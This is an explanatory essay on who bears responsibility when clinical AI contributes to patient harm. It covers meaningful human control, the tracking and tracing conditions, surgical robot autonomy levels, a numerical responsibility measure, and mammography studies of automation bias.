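# Responsibility for clinical AI: meaningful human control, the right to explanation, and oversight before or after use

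## Why responsibility is hard to assign when AI supports a medical decision

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and informs or makes a decision about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or triage. When it works as decision support, a clinician considers its output and then decides. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician approving it first. There are degrees of automation in between. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) applies the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation), and puts current endoscopy software at the lower levels.

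When patients come to harm after a decision that clinical AI informed or made, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. Several people and organisations have usually contributed, and each had only some of the facts.

### A missed lung cancer

Suppose a CT scan of a woman's chest shows a small nodule in one lung. The hospital's software rates the nodule as low risk. The radiologist looks at the images and the rating, and agrees. Hospital policy doesn't require a follow-up scan for low-risk nodules, so nobody books one. Eighteen months later, the woman has lung cancer that began in that nodule.

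The case is invented, but the software is realistic. Optellum sells a tool that sorts lung nodules into ten risk categories, which *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* (2025) tested on patients of a chest hospital in Heidelberg. Software of this general kind does under-rate nodules. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026), a Siemens Healthineers program read 990 scans. In 23 cases it missed a lesion that the study had classed as positive or intermediate, and in six more it assigned too low a category. None of these 29 lesions was among the cancers treated during the study, and all of them counted as negative under newer criteria, so the pilot shows that the software made errors but not that the errors harmed patients.

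Four parties might have to answer for the missed cancer.

- The developer knew how often its software under-rated cancers in the test data. It knew nothing about this woman. It could have set a more cautious threshold, trained the software on more scans of unusual nodules, or displayed the miss rate next to the rating.
- The regulator had read the developer's evidence, and could have demanded more of it or kept the product off the market. It is an unlikely defendant, because sovereign immunity usually shields regulators from liability.
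- The hospital chose the software and wrote the rule that a low rating means no follow-up. It could have tried the software on its own old scans first, and it could have written a different rule.
- The radiologist had the images in front of her and could have ordered another scan. She did not know how the software had arrived at its rating or, unless someone had told her, how often such ratings were wrong.

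Several people within a hospital can be held responsible. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) gives an example from Germany, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment. A patient may also sue the attending physician personally.

Writers on the subject tend to hold the clinician responsible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a literature review, found thirteen papers that do so. Two others pointed out that vendors, developers and designers of hospital workflows increasingly influence the clinician's decisions. Radiologists are split. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout* (2026), 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and manufacturer to share it.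 A doctor interviewed in Britain for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025) accepted that doctors sign the treatment orders, but asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

### Blame, liability, answerability and the duty to prevent harm

Part of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes between causing an event, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible.

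*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses a different list, separating culpability from the duty to explain oneself and from the duty to promote good outcomes. Four senses of responsibility matter in the nodule case.

Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and has no good excuse. The radiologist deserves blame if she signed off the rating without looking at the scan, but perhaps not if she looked carefully and any competent colleague would have agreed with her.

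Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. It often follows blame, but the law can also impose it on people who did nothing wrong. Bleher and Braun mention pet owners, who may have to pay for damage they could not foresee or directly control.

Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to those it affects. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, distinguishes it from blame with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, yet he owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. On the view that Giubilini takes from Maximilian Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it caused the damage, but had no obligation to guard against breaking vases,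 and so owes no explanation. The radiologist, like the driver, is answerable, because she has a professional duty to protect her patients and her decision contributed to the harm. She may have a good answer, for instance that the software is more accurate than she is.

People have a duty to prevent harm before any occurs, and whether or not it ever does. The developer has a duty to test the software, for example, and the hospital has a duty to choose its tools carefully. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for assigning these duties fairly: a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A hospital fails the last criterion if it tells radiologists to catch the software's mistakes but also to read twice as many scans because they have the software.

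Causation underlies all of this, but it does little to narrow down who is responsible. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The rating, the radiologist's agreement, the follow-up rule and the regulator's decision to allow the product onto the market can all pass that test. The software is therefore among the causes, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from blame and liability. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

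### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. A responsibility gap occurs when someone is wronged through an AI system and no human meets both conditions.

The idea goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argued that an operator who switches on an ordinary machine accepts responsibility for the results as long as it behaves as its manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. This only works if somebody can predict what the machine will do. A neural network contains no list of rules that a programmer could read and correct, so the programmer has to run test cases and check the outputs. If the network keeps learning during use, the test results go out of date. Matthias concluded that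 nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers built it to miss as few cancers as possible, which meant more false alarms. A false alarm causes a healthy person distress and expense, but Matthias thinks the programmer made the right trade-off and deserves no blame for it, provided the program's limits were clear beforehand. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert confirm each diagnosis, but rejects this because the program was meant for places that have no such expert.

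This argument is weaker in the nodule case, where an expert was present. Suppose also that the developer finished training the software before sale, so that it did not change in use. Nobody could have predicted that it would get this particular nodule wrong, but the developer knew roughly how many it would get wrong. Such statistics seem to matter in medicine, though Matthias sets them aside because a good average does not rule out a particular error. A hospital that knows its software misses, say, one cancer in twenty can decide to rescan low-risk patients after six months, and it can deserve blame for deciding not to.

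A responsibility gap can also arise without a learning machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual has enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame for it. Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens described this problem in the study of government and large organisations. In the nodule case, the developer knew the miss rate, the radiologist saw the patient's scan, and the hospital decided what a low rating would lead to. Together they had what they needed to prevent the harm. AI makes the problem worse by adding contributors and a component that none of them can fully inspect.

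Some philosophers accept gaps in blame without much concern. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses although everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is still disputed. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. Giubilini responds that Tigard is right only if responsibility means owing an account of oneself. The radiologist still owes the patient an answer even if nobody is to blame, but her answer is weaker because the software is opaque and she cannot explain why it rated the nodule as it did.

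### Diffused rather than absent

Bleher and Braun argue that AI diffuses responsibility, meaning that several people could plausibly be responsible and no rule or institution settles which of them is. They neither deny the responsibility gap nor try to bridge it, but see it as the result of managing this diffusion badly. Everyone may then wait for someone else to act, as bystanders do at an accident, and a patient who wants compensation finds nobody to claim it from. They propose better ways to monitor and control the system, a say for patients and clinicians in its design and use, and procedures for handling errors, which could include a shared fund to spread the cost of harm.

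This is the more useful description of the nodule case, where there are too many candidates for responsibility. But it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them, and having four possible defendants may leave the patient no better off than having none. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, mentions a real case from a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, yet it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

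How people divide responsibility may also affect the quality of the decision. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then revise the diagnosis. One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group received reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions.

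| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that everything was their responsibility made no detectable difference. Those who shared responsibility equally were much worse than the control group at judging their own reliability. They were also less accurate, but that difference may have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The dynamic group did better than the control group on both measures. Liu and Wu suggest that diffusion of responsibility may explain the equal group's results, but they did not measure whether physicians felt less responsible. The experiment is preliminary evidence at most, because it had only 24 physicians in each group and used written cases rather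 than patients. The reminders also would not have helped the woman with the nodule, because her radiologist and the software agreed.

### Four proposals, and what "before" and "after" refer to

There are four main proposals for addressing these problems. Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans keep enough control over a system to be morally responsible for what it does. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that this takes more than a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each output. A right to explanation would entitle patients to learn how an automated system contributed to decisions about them. Review before use means that someone tests the system, and can reject it, before it reaches patients. Once the system is in use, monitoring tracks its results, and liability law makes someone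 pay for the harm it causes.

Lawyers and policy writers often sort such measures into ex ante oversight, which comes before an event, and ex post oversight, which comes after it. These terms are ambiguous unless the event is specified, because it could be the product's entry to the market, the decision about an individual patient, or the harm. For example, the radiologist's review of the rating happens after market entry but before the decision about the patient, so it could be called either ex post or ex ante.

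| Measure in the nodule case | Market entry | Decision not to follow up | Harm from the untreated cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator reviews the developer's evidence | Before | Before | Before |
| Hospital tries the software on its old scans | After | Before | Before |
| Radiologist reviews the rating | After | Before | Before |
| Hospital explains the software's part to the patient | After | After | Before, if she hears in time |
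| Hospital audits a year of low-risk ratings | After | After | Before for some patients, after for others |
| Patient sues | After | After | After |

Two people who both want oversight "before the event" may therefore want different things. One may want the conformity assessment that the European Union's AI Act requires of producers of high-risk systems before deployment, while the other wants a doctor to look at every result. Timing also affects how useful an explanation is. A patient who learns in the first month that a program rated her nodule can ask for a second opinion, but after eighteen months she can only use the information to complain or sue. Although a lawsuit comes last, the prospect of one can have an effect before the product is on sale. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about gaps in blame partly because designers and users who expect to escape blame have less incentive to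 be careful.

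## Meaningful human control: from weapons to surgical robots and decision support

The demand for meaningful human control began in the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human involvement. Critics argued that robots could not draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between civilians and combatants, and that it was wrong in principle for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. They also argued that when a robot killed unlawfully, there might be nobody to hold responsible, which is the gap that Matthias had described.

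Armed forces commonly met the last objection by requiring an operator somewhere in the "kill chain". Critics found this too loose. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) summarises their reasons: the operator has little time, sees only part of the situation, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) quote an example from the campaign group Article 36, which first demanded meaningful human control in 2013. In the example, a weapon cannot fire until a person presses a "fire button", but she presses it every time a light comes on and has no other information, so she isn't deciding whether to fire.

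Several governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but neither officials nor engineers had a detailed account of what it meant. They disagreed even on whether a person had to approve each attack. Peter Asaro and others insisted on this, while Roorda thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when deciding to deploy the weapon. Hospitals must similarly choose between having a clinician approve every output and deciding carefully in advance where software may act alone.

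### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps her from going outside to rescue a stranger fails the first test, because she recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. Someone who acts because she has been brainwashed fails the second, because the process is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and turned the two tests into necessary conditions for controlling it.

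The first condition is tracking. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effects. It must therefore register the relevant facts and change its behaviour when the facts or the reasons change. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that you know something only if your belief tracks the truth, meaning that you would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false.

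A system can do well on a test without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classified new pictures correctly. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a lung program could learn to recognise the scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients instead of the nodules, then do equally well in a trial at that hospital and fail at the next. Probabilistic software can still meet the condition without being perfect if it responds reliably enough for its purpose, and people have to decide how reliable it must be.

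The second condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to somebody, among its designers or its users, who has "a proper moral understanding" of it. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system has to meet two requirements:

- she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
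- she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her or react to her in other moral ways because of those effects and her role.

The responsible person's understanding can come well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing he would drive.

One person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Control is missing even though nobody intends any misuse. The same could happen in the nodule case from the previous section if the developer knows the miss rate but expects radiologists to catch the errors, while the radiologist knows that she will be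 blamed but thinks the software misses almost nothing.

This is one reason why having a human in the loop is not enough to satisfy the conditions. Another is that she may be able to influence only a minor part of the process. The radiologist could disagree with the rating, but she couldn't change the hospital's rule that a low rating means no follow-up. She may also lack the information or the options to do anything except agree, or be too tired or hurried to respond to what she sees. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so if a hospital places her in the loop without these, courts may decline to convict her.

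The conditions also don't require anyone to be in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in space and time. They doubt only that commanders, who have much else to assess, will understand the weapons well enough. They also point out that simplifying a system's surroundings can improve tracking. For example, a city can give self-driving cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. By the same logic, a hospital could let its lung software rate only the types of scan on which the developer tested it.

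The definition does not specify whose reasons count or require those reasons to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. A hospital manager who sets the threshold for follow-up scans too high to save money also has meaningful control. In such cases, control allows the wrong to be attributed to someone but does not prevent it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested among lawyers.

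### Surgical robots

Surgery allows a more concrete answer because the surgeon and the robot share a physical task, so one can ask which of them moves the instrument. Ficuciello and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. They leave out levels 4 and 5, at which a robot performs an entire procedure with or without supervision, because in 2019 they regarded these as speculation. For the lower levels, they ask what a surgeon needs to be in control, and the answer differs by level. The entry for level 3 follows a later summary of their article by Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*.

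| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale and filters out tremor | Direct every movement |
| 1 | Constrains or corrects her movements, for instance by resisting when an instrument nears a forbidden region | Overrule the robot's corrections when she disagrees |
| 2 | Carries out a task that she has chosen | Watch without touching, and take over promptly |
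| 3 | Generates strategies for a task and carries one out | Select a strategy and monitor its execution |

The da Vinci system in its standard use is at level 0. It raises no new problem of responsibility, since the robot only brings the result closer to what the surgeon intended. At level 1 the robot may act against her intentions, so she needs a way to overrule it and enough time and information to judge whether she should. How much time and information she needs depends on how the robot works. She knows where the forbidden region is if she marked it herself, but she has to check more often if the robot identified it by machine learning, because its boundaries are then statistical estimates.

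Two robots at the same level can also need different supervision, as ROBODOC and STAR do at level 2. ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant. Bone is rigid, so the robot can measure it beforehand and follow a plan. STAR, a research robot at the time, stitched together the intestine of an anaesthetised pig and did better than expert surgeons on several measures of the join. Soft tissue shifts with breathing and blood flow, so STAR had to keep adjusting its plan. A surgeon supervising STAR therefore has to prepare for more surprises than one supervising ROBODOC.

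At every level, a surgeon who approves the robot's actions without the time or the grounds for an informed judgement does not have meaningful control, just as a weapons operator who presses a fire button under those conditions does not. Hospitals cannot prevent this just by buying a robot with an override switch, because the surgeon must also be able to tell when to press it.

Ficuciello and colleagues nevertheless think that control may have to yield in some emergencies because of beneficence, the duty to do what is good for the patient. If the robot can save the patient only by acting without interruption, insisting that the surgeon be able to interrupt it would harm the patient. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) again find possible conflicts between control and the patient's benefit, in emergency surgery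 and microsurgery. Microsurgery is a hard case because some of it is at the limit of what human hands can do. A surgeon who watches ROBODOC can finish the operation herself if the robot fails. But if a robot is joining vessels too small for her to stitch, she may be unable to continue after stopping it, so stopping may be the worse choice.

Whether this means giving up control depends on the definition of control. Ficuciello and colleagues mean the surgeon's control during the operation. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, a hospital could keep meaningful control over a robot that nobody may interrupt if someone who understood the robot decided beforehand in which emergencies it should act alone, and accepted that others would hold her responsible for it. Patients would also have a say if surgeons told them, when asking for consent, who could overrule the robot and when.

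### Decision support

Clinicians may not always be free to ignore software that only gives advice, although that freedom makes such software seem less of a problem. If colleagues and managers expect a lot from a program, a doctor may find it hard to leave it switched off or to decide against its output. Braun, Hummel and colleagues raise this concern in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, a summary of their 2020 article. They distinguish software that works as a conventional tool, like a stethoscope, from software that is integrated into decision-making and from fully automated systems.

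Braun and colleagues argue that whether such pressure undermines control depends partly on how strong the evidence is that relying on the software serves the patient better than the alternatives. Some risk and uncertainty remain even when the evidence is strong, and they want clinicians and patients to deliberate about these together. They also want patients to be "comanagers" of the data on which the software depends. This gives the patient a part in controlling the system, which she does not have in the accounts that started from weapons.

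*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) takes the point about pressure further by distinguishing software that supports a decision from software that effectively influences it. An officially advisory program can effectively influence a decision if clinicians routinely defer to it, if its output determines who is eligible for treatment, or if the hospital makes it difficult to depart from the recommendation. All three could apply in the nodule case. The radiologist formally made the decision, but a low rating also took the woman off the follow-up list, and reversing that would have meant challenging the hospital's rule.

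### What medical writers mean by control

Braun and colleagues called meaningful human control an attractive but fuzzy notion. Hille and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier article, then examined how fuzzy it was. They searched five databases for publications up to September 2021 that applied the term to health, and added relevant documents from an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. This gave them 42 records. They took 168 passages from these records and coded each for who controls what, when, how and why.

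Hille and colleagues found no stated purpose for the control in most passages (124). Where a purpose was given, it was usually to keep the system in line with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) or to make someone responsible (22). Only 8 of the 42 records mentioned tracking or tracing, although the records that discussed the conditions of control described both as central. Twenty-eight records contained no more than a paragraph or two on meaningful human control.

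| Question | Answers, by number of passages |
|---|---|
| Who exercises control? | Clinicians 25, patients 5, designers 4 |
| When? | Unspecified 146, forward-looking 12, continuous 8, retrospective 3 |
| In what way? | By exercising control directly 29, by monitoring 19 |

The figures on timing matter most for the choice between oversight before and after use. Forward-looking authors want to shape what the system will do. Those who favour continuous control want an operator to be able to question the system as it runs. Retrospective authors want to establish whether anyone was in control when something went wrong. Each approach requires different people and different records, but an author who does not specify the timing can agree with all three. The review cannot show whether writers have become clearer since 2021, and its counts of how often they mention an idea do not measure how good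 the idea is.

Hille and colleagues propose dividing control into three activities. Enabling control means creating the conditions for it, which falls mostly to designers, lawmakers and researchers. The clinician enacts control, perhaps with the patient. Evaluating control means checking whether anyone had it. The activities form a cycle, in which evaluators' findings lead to changes in design and practice. For the lung software, the developer would enable control by displaying the miss rate, and the radiologist would enact it by reading the scan for herself. An evaluator might look at how long radiologists spent on each scan and how often they overruled the software. The literature neglects evaluation, and Hille and colleagues found hardly any passages that named someone to do it.

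They also warn of a "labelling gap", which arises when people treat meaningful human control as a certificate that justifies using a system. Using a system can be irresponsible even when it is under meaningful human control. For example, the hospital should not buy the lung software if it performs worse than the radiologist does alone, even if she understands it perfectly, has plenty of time and can overrule any rating.

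### Control as a condition and control as a duty

The literature describes two relationships between control and responsibility. In the usual one, a clinician can be morally responsible for an outcome only if she had meaningful control over the process that produced it. Hille and colleagues found a second, in which responsibility comes first and the clinician has a duty to make sure she is in control. They draw it from Ficuciello and colleagues, who write that a surgeon might be responsible for damage by an autonomous robot because she failed to control it properly. She could rebut the accusation by showing that she had carefully done everything her supervisory role required.

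These ideas seem to lead to opposite conclusions about a radiologist who approves every rating without looking. If control is a condition for blame, she might claim that she had none and so cannot be blamed for the missed cancer, but if it is a duty, she is at fault for neglecting it.

Tracing resolves much of this conflict. Van den Hoven had earlier discussed airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system because there is no time to do otherwise. A pilot locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a crash may have no control at that moment. But he had an obligation to check his working environment beforehand, or to have others check it, and his responsibility can be traced back to his failure to do so. Similarly, a radiologist who could have looked at the scans but chose not to is responsible for having no control, and therefore for the result.

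The harder disagreement is about who bears the duty. The pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed him, responsibility traces back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore also oblige designers to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. The duties Porter and colleagues want to assign must be achievable with the support available, and a radiologist with ten seconds per scan cannot fulfil a duty to control software. In that case, the department that set the pace has failed in its own duty.

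Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, place the duties on the people who determined or influenced how the system operated, including its programmers and users. In their view, the system cannot have duties because it is not aware of its decisions as its own. They also argue against fully automated systems in medicine. This does not follow from the tracking and tracing conditions, because a system can satisfy both without anyone approving its individual outputs. The case against full automation therefore needs another reason, such as the risk to patients or the value of a doctor's presence.

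### A 2026 proposal for the clinic

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) offers such a reason. It compares meaningful human control with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. In the paper's reading, the Act is about whether a system is safe to operate, which the provider and the hospital determine before a patient arrives. Meaningful human control is about whether using the system is appropriate for a particular patient. Only a clinician in conversation with the patient can determine that, because it depends on what she values and how she lives. For example, software may correctly calculate that a treatment offers the best chance of survival to a patient who would rather have fewer months at home.

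They make five demands.

- The clinician's judgement takes precedence, and she may set aside any recommendation that does not fit the patient.
- Nobody may force her to follow the software, openly or through the design of the workflow.
- She can reconstruct how the software contributed to a decision and understands enough to recognise its blind spots.
- Patients know when AI is involved in their care, what it is for and where its limits lie.
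- The clinician chooses which of the available tools to use in a given case.

The demand about workflow is the most practical of the five. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe image-reading software that moves on automatically when the radiologist accepts a finding but prompts her for a justification when she disagrees. She is formally free to overrule it, but each disagreement takes time, and a tired reader with a long list will disagree less. They want disagreeing with the output to be as easy as accepting it, and they expect hospitals to protect clinicians from audits and performance targets that punish justified departures. They argue that warning people about automation bias is no substitute for these measures.

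The proposal departs in two ways from the ideas it builds on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a designer or a manager to be the person who has control, whereas Omeljančiuk and colleagues assign control to the doctor at the bedside. The demand about tools also reduces the patient's role, because her right to consent to a treatment does not include a right to veto the software her doctor uses to plan it. Braun and colleagues, by contrast, hoped to make patients comanagers.

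More seriously, giving the clinician the last word helps patients only if she uses it well. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that doctors have a duty to consult a tool that demonstrably reduces errors, but deny that they have a duty to defer to it. That is plausible when the disagreement is about values, but if it is about whether a nodule is malignant, and the software is right more often than the radiologist, letting her overrule it may lead to deaths. The proposal is a philosophical argument, and they leave it to later studies to test whether its five demands are adequate.

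### Measuring the human contribution

None of these accounts specifies how much a person has to contribute to a decision. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) propose a numerical measure of causal responsibility, the person's own share in bringing about an outcome. They suggest that it can also indicate the level of meaningful human control, on the premise that someone who contributes nothing is not in control.

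The measure comes from information theory. Let Y be the software's output and Z the final decision. The entropy H(Z) expresses, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about the decision before she sees the output. For a yes-or-no decision that goes each way half the time, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once she has seen the output. The person's responsibility is the ratio

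H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

the share of the uncertainty that the software's output leaves open. It is 0 if the output completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is independent of the output. Douer and Meyer write X where this formula has Z, since in decision support the human's choice is the final decision. They also print a second version of the formula, (H(X,Y) − H(X)) / H(X), which contains a slip: the conditional entropy is the joint entropy minus H(Y), so the numerator should subtract H(Y).

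Suppose software rates 500 of 1,000 scans as high risk and 500 as low, and the radiologist disagrees with 5% of the ratings in each group. Her decisions are evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the rating can predict her decision correctly 95% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. Her score is therefore 0.29. Other rates of agreement give the following scores.

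| Agreement with the software | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

These values hold only for evenly split decisions. If the software flagged 100 of the 1,000 scans, and the radiologist dismissed 25 of those and added 25 others, she would again agree with it 95% of the time, but her score would be about 0.52. Both would call most scans negative, so much of the agreement would have occurred anyway. A hospital therefore can't infer a radiologist's contribution directly from her rate of agreement.

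Douer and Meyer tested the measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predicted scores correlated strongly with the scores based on participants' behaviour, and with participants' own sense of how much they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had an excellent system. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

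*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alert in a cheese factory that tells an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operator can guess a tank's state from memory with about 90% accuracy, so even when he suspects a false alarm, the tank is almost certainly empty. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,000 shekels, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750. Because false alarms are so rare, the cheapest policy is always to follow the alert, and an operator who does so has a responsibility score of 0.

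Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator thought the man in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance and quality managers and a production worker blamed him heavily, mostly because he could have asked someone first. Five people are too few to establish how managers judge such cases, but the example shows how an employer can put someone in the loop, make obedience the only sensible policy and still blame him for obeying. The same could happen to a radiologist who uses very accurate software.

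However, the score has a serious flaw as a measure of meaningful control, because it barely distinguishes careful supervision from none. Two radiologists might each receive 1,000 scans that the software has rated correctly. One examines every image, forms her own opinion, and agrees with the software each time. The other clicks "accept" 1,000 times. Both score 0. If the software instead gets ten of the scans wrong, five in each direction, with its ratings evenly split, the careful radiologist catches all ten but scores only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while her colleague still scores 0. A third radiologist who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score of 1.

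The score measures how far a person's decisions vary independently of the software, but not why they vary. It also doesn't account for how long the person took, a limitation that the original paper on the model, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), leaves for future work. A very low score is still a useful warning, and should prompt a hospital to find out whether its radiologists are checking the software or merely confirming it. That depends on what they would have done if the software had been wrong, and the most direct way to learn this is to give them cases in which it is wrong, as researchers have done with mammograms.

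## Mammography with AI: whether readers catch the machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and mammography is now one of the main fields for studying it in medicine. Radiologists in a screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Biopsies and later check-ups establish which women had the disease. Researchers can therefore attach wrong advice to some old mammograms and see whether radiologists notice.

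### Deliberately wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was real. The system's first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

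| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

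The experiment shows that wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The comparison between right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without one.

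In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a real product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again with the software six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong about 28 of them, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

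When the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39%. When the software raised a false alarm, the readers did better than they had unaided, correctly dismissing 39% of those cases rather than 21%. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three areas but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on this mammogram when unaided, but only two did so with the software.

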